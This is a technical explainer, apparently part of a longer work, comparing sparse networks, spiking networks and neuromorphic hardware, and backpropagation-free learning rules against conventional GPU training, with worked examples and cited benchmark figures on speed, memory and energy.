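### SLIDE, a CPU program that beat a GPU

CPUs have far less arithmetic speed than GPUs, but each core can follow its own path through memory. Researchers at Rice University and Intel used this to train a sparse network faster on a CPU than the best GPU of the time could train the same network densely. The task was recommendation, on large industrial datasets that call for very wide layers. Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019), in *SLIDE*, avoided most of the arithmetic with hashing, which here means giving similar lists of numbers the same short code:

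1. Compute a code from each unit's weights and file the unit in a table under that code.
2. For each input, compute its code and look up the units filed under it. These are the units likely to respond strongly.
3. Compute only those units and treat the rest as zero.
4. Send errors back only through the active units, then refile units whose weights have changed.

An active unit only uses its connections to active units in the layer before, so the savings from the two layers multiply. If 1% of the units in each layer are active, the program uses 0.01% of the weights. That is a sparsity of 99.99%, well past the break-even point in the worked example.

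On a 44-core CPU, SLIDE took 1 hour to reach an accuracy that TensorFlow took 3.5 hours to reach on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. TensorFlow on the same CPU was more than ten times slower than SLIDE. Part of SLIDE's lead over the GPU came from careful programming, as changes to how it read memory raised its speedup from 2.7 to 3.5 times.

The sparse algorithm won on a favorable task, since hashing can skip many units in very wide layers, and against a GPU running a dense program. The result did not move AI training to CPUs, but the idea of predicting which units will respond did reach language models. Anshumali Shrivastava, one of SLIDE's creators, also worked on Deja Vu (2023), which predicts the units that a language model will need for each input. La RoSA's GPU kernel is partly based on Deja Vu's. According to Lomeli and colleagues, such predictors target models whose units already output exact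 zeros, and most current language models use a smoother activation function that doesn't produce any.

### New kernels for language models

Since 2025, several groups have tried to benefit from irregularly placed zeros on GPUs, with some success. Their results fit the estimate fairly well.

Lu and colleagues work with weights that are zero in fixed but irregular places. They write that at 50% sparsity no earlier GPU kernel could beat dense multiplication. This is partly because the position data can take up as much memory as the weights. Their method fits these weights into the two-in-four format. Where a group of four has more than two nonzeros, it moves the extras into empty slots elsewhere. It records each moved weight's old and new positions as distances from those of the previous moved weight, usually in four bits. About 18% of the nonzero weights need moving, and fewer than 1% need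 a conventional index.

On an H100, the resulting kernel beat dense multiplication with batches of 16 and 32, which its developers say is a first for a GPU with this kind of fast memory. With large batches, it was slower than NVIDIA's dense library. The headline speedup of up to 1.64 times is over another sparse kernel.

Lomeli and colleagues at Meta start from a trained language model and make hidden units in its feed-forward layers inactive. These layers hold most of a model's weights and usually contain three tables of them. The first table, the gate, sets how much each hidden unit counts. Where the gate gives zero, the chip can skip a row of one of the remaining tables and a column of the other. It must still compute the gate in full, so if a fraction s of the gate values are zero, the arithmetic shrinks by a factor of 3 / (3 − 2s), which can't exceed 3.

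They replaced the model's smooth gate function with one that outputs zero for negative numbers, and continued training with a penalty on activity until about 90% of the units were silent. The formula gives a speedup of 2.5 at that level. On a GPU with a batch of one, they measured a speedup of 2.06 for the feed-forward layers of a 5.8-billion-weight model. A gate that needs less computation raised this to 3.31, and to 3.90 at 95% sparsity.

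Quality fell slightly. In a model with 0.81 billion weights, the prediction loss rose by 0.68% with the standard gate and 0.93% with the one that needs less computation. Converting Qwen3-1.7B, an existing model, lowered its score on a set of standard tests by 1.6 points. After conversion, a model needed the equivalent of 30 to 55 extra training tokens per weight to get back to its earlier prediction loss.

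A dense network is harder to beat on large batches, where it runs near full speed. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for both training and use. With a mild penalty on activity during training, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 hidden units in a layer of the paper's 1.5-billion-weight model were active for a typical token, a sparsity of about 99.5%. The kernel packs the active units together as it computes the gate, so the chip doesn't need a separate pass to find them.

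At the largest size tested, 2 billion weights, the sparse model processed text 20.5% faster than the dense model, using 17% less energy per token, and trained 21.9% faster. Its average accuracy on seven tasks was 48.8%, against 49.1% for the dense model. The gains grew with model size, and at half a billion weights sparse training was slightly slower than dense training.

The roofline estimate suggests that sparse and dense computation would roughly tie at 99.5% sparsity, so a 20% gain is better than expected. An H100 that reads whole stretches of two-byte weights and reuses none of them between tokens would break even at about 99.7% sparsity. Cetin and colleagues note that tokens from the same text tend to activate the same units, which lets the chip reuse weights from its cache. This reuse probably helps explain their gain.

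The operation count alone would suggest a speedup much larger than 20%. The paper cites a figure of over 80% for the feed-forward layers' share of the arithmetic in larger models. At that share, skipping nearly everything in those layers except the gate would make a model about 2.1 times as fast. Even the 20% speedup required a new storage format and separate kernels for training and inference, and three of the six people who did the work are at NVIDIA.

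## Measuring spiking networks against conventional ones

The sparse language models above compute each token's activity in a single pass. Spiking networks are closer to the brain. Their units keep an internal state over time and communicate by brief all-or-nothing events called spikes, and most units are silent at any given moment. Researchers hope this will save a lot of energy, but the savings are hard to verify because many published energy figures come from a calculation that leaves out the energy used by memory.

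### One spiking neuron, step by step

Most spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is one number, the membrane potential, which rises with input and otherwise leaks away. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, a paper on spiking language models, give a common version, which in words is:

- potential now = leak factor × last potential − threshold × last spike + input now
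- spike now = 1 if the potential has reached the threshold, otherwise 0

Suppose the leak factor is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and one input neuron spikes at every step through a weight of 0.6:

| Step | Left over from last step | Reset | Input | Potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.525 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0 |
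| 5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0 |

The neuron spikes at step 3 and, if the input continues, again at step 7. If the weight were 0.5 or less, the leak would keep the potential below the threshold and the neuron would never spike.

Backpropagation doesn't work directly on this neuron. It uses how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly, and here that change is almost always zero. At step 2 the potential is 0.9, and a tiny increase in the weight still produces no spike. So backpropagation can't determine which way to change the weight.

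The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The program uses the real all-or-nothing rule to compute the spikes, but when it sends errors backward it pretends that the rule has a slope. One simple choice is a slope of 1 when the potential is within 0.3 of the threshold and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the neuron should have spiked at step 2:

1. The error is the output minus the target, 0 − 1 = −1.
2. The potential of 0.9 is close to the threshold, so the pretend slope is 1.
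3. The weight contributed in full at step 2 and at half strength from step 1, which makes 1.5 in total.
4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.15, to 0.75.

The potential at step 2 is now 1.125, and the neuron spikes.

The third item requires the program to remember what happened at step 1. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this kind of training needs more memory as the number of time steps grows, which limits it to short time spans.

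### What the time steps cost on a GPU

A typical GPU program for a spiking network stores the spikes as a table of zeros and ones and multiplies it by the full weight table at every step. A conventional network processes an image with one pass through its layers, so a spiking network that processes the same image for T steps does about T times as much work. Replacing multiplications with additions doesn't help, because a GPU's arithmetic units do a multiplication and an addition together.

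In networks without recurrent connections, the SpikingJelly library can batch the time steps, finishing all of them for one layer before it starts on the next, according to *SNNAX* (2024), a paper on another spiking-network library. This keeps the GPU busy but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

The program could skip the silent neurons instead, but the earlier estimate for large batches was that this breaks even only when about 99.8% of neurons are silent. Neurons in the spiking networks discussed below are typically silent 65 to 95% of the time.

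The T-fold penalty applies to inputs that don't change, such as photographs. If the data arrive as a stream, a conventional recurrent network also needs a pass for each step. NeuroBench, a benchmark for neuromorphic methods, includes several streaming tasks, such as object detection with event cameras and predicting the movements of non-human primates. Spiking networks are more likely to show an advantage on these tasks than on image classification.

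Speed also depends on the software library. Open Neuromorphic's *Spiking Neural Network (SNN) Library Benchmarks*, last updated in 2024, timed a forward and a backward pass through one layer of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with 16 examples of 500 steps each. SpikingJelly, which has hand-written GPU kernels, took 0.26 seconds. Libraries that use two other sets of custom kernels took 1.5 to 2 times as long. Norse and snnTorch rely on ordinary PyTorch operations, which makes new kinds of neuron easier to define but can make the libraries slower. PyTorch's automatic compiler brought Norse close to SpikingJelly's speed but sped up snnTorch only a little. Spyx, which compiles the whole training loop with Google's JAX framework, was the fastest.

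The ranking is more useful than the times, because the page gives the layer's size as both 16,000 and 512 neurons and lists more than one GPU. The page also doesn't include a conventional network for comparison. Still, the results suggest that the kernel problem that slowed capsule research is easing for spiking networks. The custom kernels work only for particular neuron models, but compilers can now come close to their speed.

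### Running a fair comparison

A fair test of a spiking network against a conventional one would go roughly like this:

1. Pick a task and tune both networks until they are equally accurate.
2. Store the conventional network's activations in a few bits. A spiking neuron that can fire up to 15 times in 15 steps has 16 possible counts, which is the same as a 4-bit number.
3. Run both on the same chip with the same batch size. If the spiking network needs a special chip, compare it with a GPU from a similar manufacturing generation.
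4. Measure the time, the peak memory, and the power at the wall socket.
5. Multiply the average power by the time to get the energy.

The last step is easy to forget. A chip that draws half the power for three times as long uses 50% more energy.

### Energy estimates that leave out memory

Many claims of energy savings come from counting operations and multiplying by a standard energy for each. *STEP* (2025), a platform for testing spiking transformers, uses 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a multiplication with an addition, and 0.9 for an addition alone. If a spiking network runs for 4 steps and 10% of its inputs spike at each step, each connection does 0.4 additions on average, using 0.36 picojoules. The network then seems to be about 13 times as efficient as a conventional one.

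But the chip also has to read the weights. *STEP* puts the cost of reading one bit from a 16-megabyte cache at 3.12 picojoules, so an 8-bit weight costs 25 picojoules, over five times as much as the multiplication. If every spike needs a new read, the totals change:

| | Arithmetic only (picojoules) | With weight reads (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking, 4 steps, 10% active | 0.36 | 10.3 |
| Conventional, every input used | 4.6 | 29.6 |
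| Conventional, skipping the 80% of inputs that are zero | 0.92 | 5.9 |

The spiking network's advantage drops from 13-fold to about threefold, and it does worse than a conventional network that skips its zeros. The table still overstates the spiking network's advantage because it omits reading and writing every neuron's potential, which the chip must do at each step. *Sustainable AI* (2025), a mathematical treatment of spiking networks, adds that chips for conventional networks typically keep data close to the arithmetic units and reuse it several times before fetching more.

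*STEP* found the same pattern when it compared a spiking transformer with a conventional one whose numbers use few bits. The spiking model used slightly less energy for arithmetic but more once memory was included.

Counting memory doesn't always change which network uses less energy. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) reports that its spiking network used 12.5 times less energy than a conventional one. In a separate estimate of data movement, the spiking network used slightly more energy, but it still used less overall. That estimate assumes 10 to 100 picojoules for every 64 bits moved, which is 2 to 20 times less per bit than *STEP*'s figure. Readers need to know what a paper assumes about memory to judge such a result.

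The most careful re-examination is *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, by Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024). They credit earlier work by Dampfhoffer and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues with showing that operation counts alone can't determine which kind of network uses less energy. They pair each spiking network with a conventional one that has the same structure and just enough bits to represent the same spike counts. They then estimate the energy both would use on a chip with many small cores, each with its weights in local memory.

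In their model, an addition takes about 0.05 picojoules, while sending a spike to a neighboring core takes 3, a figure from Loihi, Intel's research chip for spiking networks. With 5 time steps, a spiking network uses less energy than its conventional twin only if fewer than 5.7% of its inputs spike at each step. The threshold ranges from 3.4% to 10.8% when they change the assumed energy for data movement by half in either direction. They take 4 steps and 10% activity as typical of well-known spiking designs, which would therefore use more energy than their conventional twins.

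They also measured activity in real networks and put the numbers into the model. For VGG16, an older image network, on a set of small photographs:

| Time steps | Spiking accuracy | Twin's accuracy | Spiking energy ÷ twin's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 2.24 |

The spiking network matches its conventional twin's energy use only at 3 steps, where both networks are about 11 points less accurate than at 7. The spiking network compares worse on language tasks. A spiking version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, running for 15 steps, is estimated to use 3.8 times as much energy as its twin. This ratio is close to 15 ÷ 4 because the spiking network moves one bit 15 times, while its twin moves 4 bits once.

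These results come from a model, not from measurements on a chip. The model also ignores the energy of scheduling events, and that omission probably favors the spiking networks slightly. Under the standard assumptions, the spiking network uses less energy than the conventional one in 1 of 12 versions of VGG16. If sending a bit as a spike takes 4 times as much energy as sending it in a dense stream, instead of 12 times, the spiking network uses less in 11 of the 12. With a code in which each active neuron fires exactly once, it uses less in 7. So a spiking network could plausibly save energy if people designed the chip and the code together, but it won't do so just because it has spikes.

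### Simulating a piece of brain

Neuroscientists use spiking networks to simulate brains, and they have measured how real machines perform on these simulations. Their standard benchmark is a model of the cortex under one square millimeter of brain surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million connections. The simulator updates every neuron at least once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time.

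Based on figures in *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on this benchmark, the model produces about 2.47 million spikes in ten simulated seconds, or about 25 per time step. Only about 0.03% of the neurons spike at each step. A dense program would have to read a table of 6 billion weights at each of 100,000 steps, which would take about 20 minutes on an RTX 4090. GeNN, a simulator that reads only the connections of neurons that spiked, takes 2.7 seconds on that card. At this level of activity, skipping silent neurons clearly saves time on a GPU.

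Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, were the first to show how well GPUs could run spiking networks. One V100 GPU ran the model at about half the speed of a real brain. That was faster than both a cluster of ordinary processors and SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester machine that links many small processors through a network for spikes. Even a cheap gaming GPU was faster than SpiNNaker. The GPUs they tested used up to 14 times less energy per connection activated than either the cluster or SpiNNaker. They measured power at the wall socket for every GPU except the V100, which they didn't have on site.

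Later results changed the picture. Senk and colleagues list these, among others:

| Year | System | Chip process (nanometers) | Seconds to simulate one second | Microjoules per connection activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 cluster nodes | 22 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 130 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | V100 GPU | 12 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 130 | 1 | 0.60 |
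| 2023 | RTX 4090 GPU | 5 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs (neuroAIx) | 28 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker became 20 times faster in a year on the same kind of chip, thanks to better software and twice as many boards. So Knight and Nowotny's comparison was fair at the time, but it underestimated what the neuromorphic machine could do. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* shows that energy figures also depend heavily on the task. It cites 5.9 microjoules for SpiNNaker's first run of the benchmark, somewhat more than in the table, compared with 0.02 and 0.11 in earlier reports.

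The manufacturing process also matters. The RTX 4090 uses about an eighth of the energy that SpiNNaker does, but its transistors are several generations newer. neuroAIx uses much older chips than the RTX 4090, yet it runs five times as fast on about two-thirds of the energy. This supports Hooker's argument, since a design that fits the method can make up for a large manufacturing disadvantage.

However, the benchmark doesn't involve learning. Senk and colleagues point out that a simulator can pass the accuracy test even if it replaces the individual weights in a neuron population with their average, and can generate connections as it runs instead of storing them. That saves a lot of memory, but a network that learns needs a separate weight for each connection. Knight and Nowotny note in an abstract in *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) that even small mammals have trillions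 of synapses, each typically taking at least 32 bits, so a simulation of that size needs terabytes of memory.

Senk and colleagues' table has no results for two newer neuromorphic chips, Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2, so it can't show how they would compare with a current GPU. The circuit is also small for machine learning, with less than a twentieth as many connections as a 7-billion-weight language model. A neuromorphic chip that does well on it might still perform poorly on a network too large for its on-chip memory.

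### Spiking language models

SpikingBrain is the best-known attempt to bring spikes to language models. Pan, Feng and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-7B, an existing transformer, into models with 7 and 76 billion weights. They dropped the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron because, they write, its changes over time make large-scale training complex and unstable, and its fixed threshold leaves many neurons silent or overactive.

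The paper's replacement turns each activation into a whole number in one step. It divides the activation by a threshold and rounds the result. The threshold is the average size of the activations divided by a constant. For example, the activations 0.2, −0.1, 0.9 and 0 have an average size of 0.3, so a constant of 2 gives a threshold of 0.15. The results are 1, −1, 6 and 0, which the paper calls spike counts. An event-driven chip could later expand the 6, which is 110 in binary, into two spikes over three steps.

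On a GPU, SpikingBrain multiplies whole numbers directly, without expanding them into spikes. Networks trained in snnTorch or SpikingJelly do compute real spikes during training and use the surrogate gradient only for the errors. SpikingBrain's neurons also have no leak and carry no potential from one token to the next. During training, errors pass backward through the rounding as if it weren't there, much as they do when engineers train ordinary networks to be stored in fewer bits. SpikingBrain is therefore a spiking network mainly in name, at least until it runs on a chip that uses the spikes.

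Pan and colleagues report that the 7-billion-weight model starts answering a 4-million-token prompt over 100 times faster than a standard transformer. The gain comes from replacing standard attention, which compares every token with every earlier one, with versions that need less computation. The model's results on GPUs are therefore weak evidence about the effect of spikes.

Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built the successor, *SpikingBrain2.0*, by converting Qwen3-4B, using fewer than 7,000 GPU hours for the text and image versions together. The text model starts answering a 4-million-token prompt 10 times faster than the original, again because of its attention design. At 128,000 tokens it still starts sooner, but then takes about 40% longer to generate each token. It averaged 66.3 across eight standard tests, against 69.6 for the original. The drop was far larger in competition mathematics,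 where the reasoning version solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems, against 77% for the original. Extra training raised its score to 47%.

The team made two low-precision versions of the trained model. One uses 8-bit whole numbers that a neuromorphic chip could expand into spikes, and it loses 0.69% in accuracy. The other uses 8-bit floating-point numbers and has no spikes. They built this version for NVIDIA's GPUs because neuromorphic hardware "is not yet widely available". On H100s it was 1.03 to 2.52 times as fast as the 16-bit version, depending on prompt length.

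To estimate what the spikes could save, they designed a circuit that multiplies matrices by adding up spikes, and simulated it in detail without building a chip. When the model runs in this form, 64% of the possible spikes don't occur. The circuit took up 71% less area and drew 47% less power than a conventional 8-bit circuit at the same clock speed. The 8-bit circuit is a better baseline than the 16-bit floating-point arithmetic used for the first SpikingBrain's claim of a 40-fold theoretical saving. But the comparison omits the time per multiplication, and the spiking circuit reads each 8-bit number in seven steps. If the conventional circuit finishes the same multiplication in one step, the spiking one would use more energy, despite drawing about half the power.

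## Measuring learning rules that do without backpropagation

The spiking networks described above still learn mostly by backpropagation, using an artificial slope where the neuron's actual firing rule has none. Many researchers doubt that brains can learn this way, because changing one connection would require knowing the weights of all the connections between it and the output. They have proposed local learning rules instead, and some of these would also avoid hardware overhead that backpropagation requires. In tests so far, the local rules have mostly either needed several times as much arithmetic, which better hardware can help with, or learned less from the same examples, which it can't.

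### What backpropagation costs

Backpropagation trains a layer with about three matrix multiplications of similar size: one computes the layer's outputs, one sends errors back through it, and one computes the weight changes. No layer can change its weights until the forward pass has finished and the errors have come back through all the layers after it.

Meanwhile the chip has to store activations, the outputs of the units in every layer. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much memory this takes for a language model with about 400 million weights. With a batch of four texts of 4,096 tokens, activations took up 27.7 of the 29.2 gigabytes of GPU memory that training used at its peak.

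In recurrent networks, as in spiking ones, the memory also grows with the number of time steps, because backpropagation through time treats each step as another layer. The usual remedy is truncated backpropagation, which sends errors back through only the last few steps. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) compares two window lengths on a looped language model with 388 million weights, which passes its state through the same layers repeatedly. A window of 8 steps used 31.7 gigabytes of memory, and a window of 4 used 22.3. In about 54 hours of training, the shorter window allowed 23% more weight updates and ended with a slightly lower loss on test text, though the ranking on other tests varied. Local rules therefore have to beat truncated as well as full backpropagation. The weakness of truncation is that the network gets no error signal about anything that happened before the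 window.

A learning rule that used only nearby signals could in principle update each layer's weights without waiting for a backward pass and discard that layer's activations immediately. A recurrent network could then learn while it runs.

### Feedback alignment

In the first section's example, unit A had an error of −1 and weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, so backpropagation sent back −2, 1 and −0.5. Feedback alignment replaces the weights with fixed random numbers when it sends errors back. If those numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and −0.6, the unit sends back −0.3, −0.8 and 0.6. Two of the three signs are wrong, but during training the forward weights often align with the random numbers, and the errors sent back become useful.

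Feedback alignment, which sends the error backward through fixed random weights, solves a biological problem, since the brain has no obvious way to keep the forward and backward weights equal. It doesn't reduce the work or memory needed on a GPU, which still does three matrix multiplications per layer and stores every activation, and must now store the random weights too. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer, so all layers can compute their weight changes at once after the forward pass.

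Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, ran what they believed was the first test of such rules on ImageNet. They also tried target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of an error and computes the targets with extra connections trained to run the network in reverse. Some variants came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and small photographs. On ImageNet, feedback alignment misclassified 93.1% of the images and target propagation 98.3 to 99.4%, compared with 71.4% for backpropagation and 99.9% for random guessing.

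Backpropagation also scored poorly, because the networks didn't reuse weights across the image as convolutional networks do. Bartunov and colleagues thought that brains couldn't reuse weights this way. Direct feedback alignment has no score because it needs weights from the output to every unit in every layer, and these didn't fit on a 16-gigabyte GPU. The other alternatives to backpropagation ran but learned very little.

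### Predictive coding

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next one. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors, and training reduces it in two ways:

1. Run the network forward, then fix the output at the correct answer.
2. Let every hidden layer adjust its activity, a little at a time, to lower the energy. This is the settling phase.
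3. Change each weight in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end.

A small example is a chain with an input of 1, one hidden unit and one output unit, joined by weights of 1. The forward pass gives 1 at both units, but the correct output is 2. Fixing the output at 2 creates an error of 1 between the hidden unit and the output, while the error between the input and the hidden unit is still 0. If each step changes the hidden unit's activity by a quarter of the difference between the two errors, the activity goes from 1 to 1.25, 1.375 and 1.4375, and approaches 1.5, where both errors are 0.5. Updating the weights at that point with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the first by 0.05 and the second by 0.075, while backpropagation would raise both by 0.1.

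The settling phase is expensive. For a ten-layer network with layers of equal size, backpropagation takes about 30 matrix multiplications. Suppose predictive coding settles for ten steps, which is about the minimum, because a correction moves back only one layer per step. In sequence, the cost is:

- 10 multiplications for the forward pass
- 200 for settling, since each layer needs one per step to make its prediction and one to pass its error back
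- 10 for the weight changes

That makes 220, or 7.3 times as many as backpropagation. For T settling steps the ratio is (2T + 2) / 3.

Predictive coding looks better if the layers can work in parallel. With a separate chip for each layer, a settling step takes as long as 2 multiplications instead of 20. The forward pass takes as long as 10 multiplications, settling 20 and the weight changes 1, for a total of 31, which is about what backpropagation takes on one chip. But ten chips running backpropagation could each take a tenth of the batch and finish in the time of about 3 multiplications, ignoring communication. Running the layers in parallel saves time, but the chips still do all 220 multiplications. On a single GPU with a large batch it doesn't save time either, because one layer's multiplication already fills the chip.

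Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, timed backpropagation and predictive coding with PCX, a library they wrote for predictive coding. On an A100, one pass through the training data took a five-layer image network 1.61 seconds with backpropagation and 5.33 seconds with predictive coding. For a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories, the times were 7.59 and 54.60 seconds. PCX ran 2.5 to 4.6 times as fast as an older library, so some of the earlier slowness was due to software. PCX's running time still grows with the number of layers, because the compiler can run layers in parallel only if they all have the same size.

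They also compared accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The table shows the best variant of each method:

| Network | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 (5 layers) | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| VGG-7 | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| VGG-9 | 60.7% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-18 (18 layers) | 29.5% | 72.3% |

Backpropagation did best with the deepest network, while predictive coding got worse with every added layer. Pinchetti and colleagues found that the energy that drives learning in predictive coding stays near the output. Small settling steps gave the best accuracy, but in a three-layer network they left the first hidden layer with about a millionth of the last layer's energy, so the first layer had almost nothing to learn from.

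*μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) later trained deeper networks, of up to 128 layers, by rescaling the weights so that activity neither fades nor explodes as it passes forward through the layers. These networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, as do PCX's networks with three hidden layers. The μPC networks used as many settling steps as they had hidden layers, so by the formula above the deepest one needed about 86 times the arithmetic of backpropagation. With a single step, accuracy fell, and it fell further in deeper networks.

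*Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports more useful results from changing both the settling and the weight updates. On Tiny ImageNet, a 15-layer network reached 42.5% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for backpropagation, and a second version reached 53.0%, compared with 53.2%.

Predictive coding has no memory advantage in an ordinary network, because the chip must store every layer's activity and error while they settle. But this storage doesn't grow with the number of settling steps. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) use this property in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* by joining the first and last hidden layers into a loop of at most four layers. Activity circulates while the network settles, so a long settling phase acts like a deep network, and errors never have far to travel.

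Their plain loop solved 97% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles. A version one-tenth the size, which settles in several rounds and starts each round from its last answer, solved 99.3%. They also trained a looped transformer on TinyStories and WikiText-103, which they describe as the largest language datasets anyone has tried with predictive coding. It matched a same-sized deep equilibrium model, which applies one block to its own output until the result stops changing. These datasets are small by current standards, and the comparison leaves out ordinary transformers. Still, this is a better use of settling than in a feedforward network, because the steps help to compute the answer instead of only producing the learning signal.

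### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation works for any system that settles into a low-energy state, including physical ones such as networks of resistors. It compares two states:

1. Fix the input and let the system settle freely.
2. Pull the output slightly toward the correct answer, with a strength β, and let the system settle again.
3. For each weight, take the difference between the two states in how the energy responds to that weight, and divide it by β.

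As β approaches zero, this method gives the same weight changes as backpropagation. In the chain above with β = 0.1, the hidden unit's error settles at 0.083, and dividing by β gives 0.83, compared with 1 for backpropagation. The centered version also pushes the output away from the answer with the same strength and compares the two nudged states, which gives 1.04.

A GPU has to simulate the settling that a physical system does by itself. With the energy function of predictive coding, an ordinary forward pass gives the free state, which saves one of the two settling phases. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports a ten-layer convolutional network trained this way on full-size ImageNet images. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 13.23% of the test images, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation.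 This is a large improvement on how the methods did in 2018.

The best version tested was the centered one, which settles twice for every batch. At ten steps per phase, it would take about 14 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation. A version with one phase nudged in a random direction needs about half as much arithmetic as the centered one and remained competitive on ImageNet.

### Objectives for each layer

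Another approach is to train each layer on its own objective, without sending errors back from the output. In Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022), each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, such as an image paired with the wrong label. The strength of the response, called goodness, is the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs, so a layer that outputs 1 and 2 has a goodness of 5. With a threshold of 3, the estimated probability that the example is real is the logistic function of 5 − 3, or about 88%. Training adjusts the layer's weights to raise this probability for real examples and lower it for fake ones.

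The chip can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. Each pair of real and fake examples requires four dense matrix multiplications per layer, two for the forward passes and two for the weight changes, compared with three for backpropagation. In theory, this suits a GPU very well.

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, trained transformers on the same amount of text with three methods: backpropagation, forward-forward, and a rule that has each layer predict the next token directly. They report perplexity, where lower is better:

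| Weights | Backpropagation | Each layer predicts the next token | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-forward barely improved between the two larger sizes, and both local methods fell further behind as the models grew. Wu and colleagues give two reasons. Every layer changes at once, so each one learns from inputs that keep shifting. The layers' responses to different examples also become more alike with depth, which leaves later layers little information for telling the examples apart. The proofs rest on strong assumptions, but the experiments show both effects.

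Some small tests are more favorable to these rules. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) lists a forward-forward variant at 35.7% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, against 35.6% for a plain convolutional network of similar size. But the 35.6% baseline is weak, since a different five-layer network reached 44.9% with backpropagation in the PCX benchmark.

Moon and colleagues compromise by using backpropagation inside blocks of layers, with no errors passing between blocks. Each block except the last gets a temporary output head, which predicts the next token during training (the first block's head also predicts the token after that). If every block has its own GPU, the results for the 400-million-weight model are:

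| Blocks | Test loss | Peak memory on one GPU | Extra training arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 2.418 | 29.2 gigabytes | None |
| 2 | 2.445 | 21.0 gigabytes | 22% |
| 4 | 2.480 | 15.8 gigabytes | 48% |

The four-block model's perplexity is about 6% higher than with ordinary training. With simpler heads, all four blocks reached nearly the same loss, so the later blocks added little to the first. The memory saving is modest because every block needs a head that scores the entire vocabulary. The blocks also don't have to send errors to each other, which would help people who train one model over slow connections between machines.

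### Learning while the network runs

Real-time recurrent learning lets a recurrent network learn as it runs, without storing its history, by tracking exactly how much each weight has influenced the current state. For example, suppose a network has a single unit whose state is w times its previous state plus an input. If w is 0.5, the state starts at 0 and the input is always 1, the first three states are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The influence of w on each new state is the previous state plus w times the previous influence, which gives 0, 1 and 2, so each step uses only values from the step before. If the third state should have been 2, the error is −0.25, and a step size of 0.1 raises w by 0.1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.05.

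A network of n units has n² recurrent weights, and each weight can influence each unit, so the table of influences has n³ entries. Updating it means multiplying the n × n weight table by this n × n² table, which takes n⁴ multiplications at every step. For 1,000 units, the table has a billion entries. Backpropagation through time would have to run for a million steps on one sequence before it stored that many numbers. Each update of the table takes a trillion multiplications, compared with a million to run the network for one step, and doubling the number of units multiplies the update's work by 16.

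This is dense matrix multiplication, so a GPU would run it at close to full speed, but it requires a million times too much computation.

E-prop, short for eligibility propagation, is an approximation that needs less memory and arithmetic. For each connection, it keeps one number, the eligibility trace, which records how the connection has recently affected its receiving unit through that unit's own internal state. E-prop ignores effects that pass through other units. The weight change is the trace times a learning signal, which indicates whether the unit's output should have been higher or lower. A fully connected network of 1,000 units needs a million traces, and updating them takes about as much arithmetic as running the network.

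The traces fit the chip poorly because every sequence in a batch has its own set. With 512 sequences and four bytes per trace, the chip must read and write about 4 billion bytes at each step. This takes an H100 about 1.2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for running the network takes about one microsecond. For the simplest kinds of unit, a program can avoid this memory traffic because each trace is the product of one number from the sending unit and one from the receiving unit, so the update becomes an ordinary matrix multiplication.

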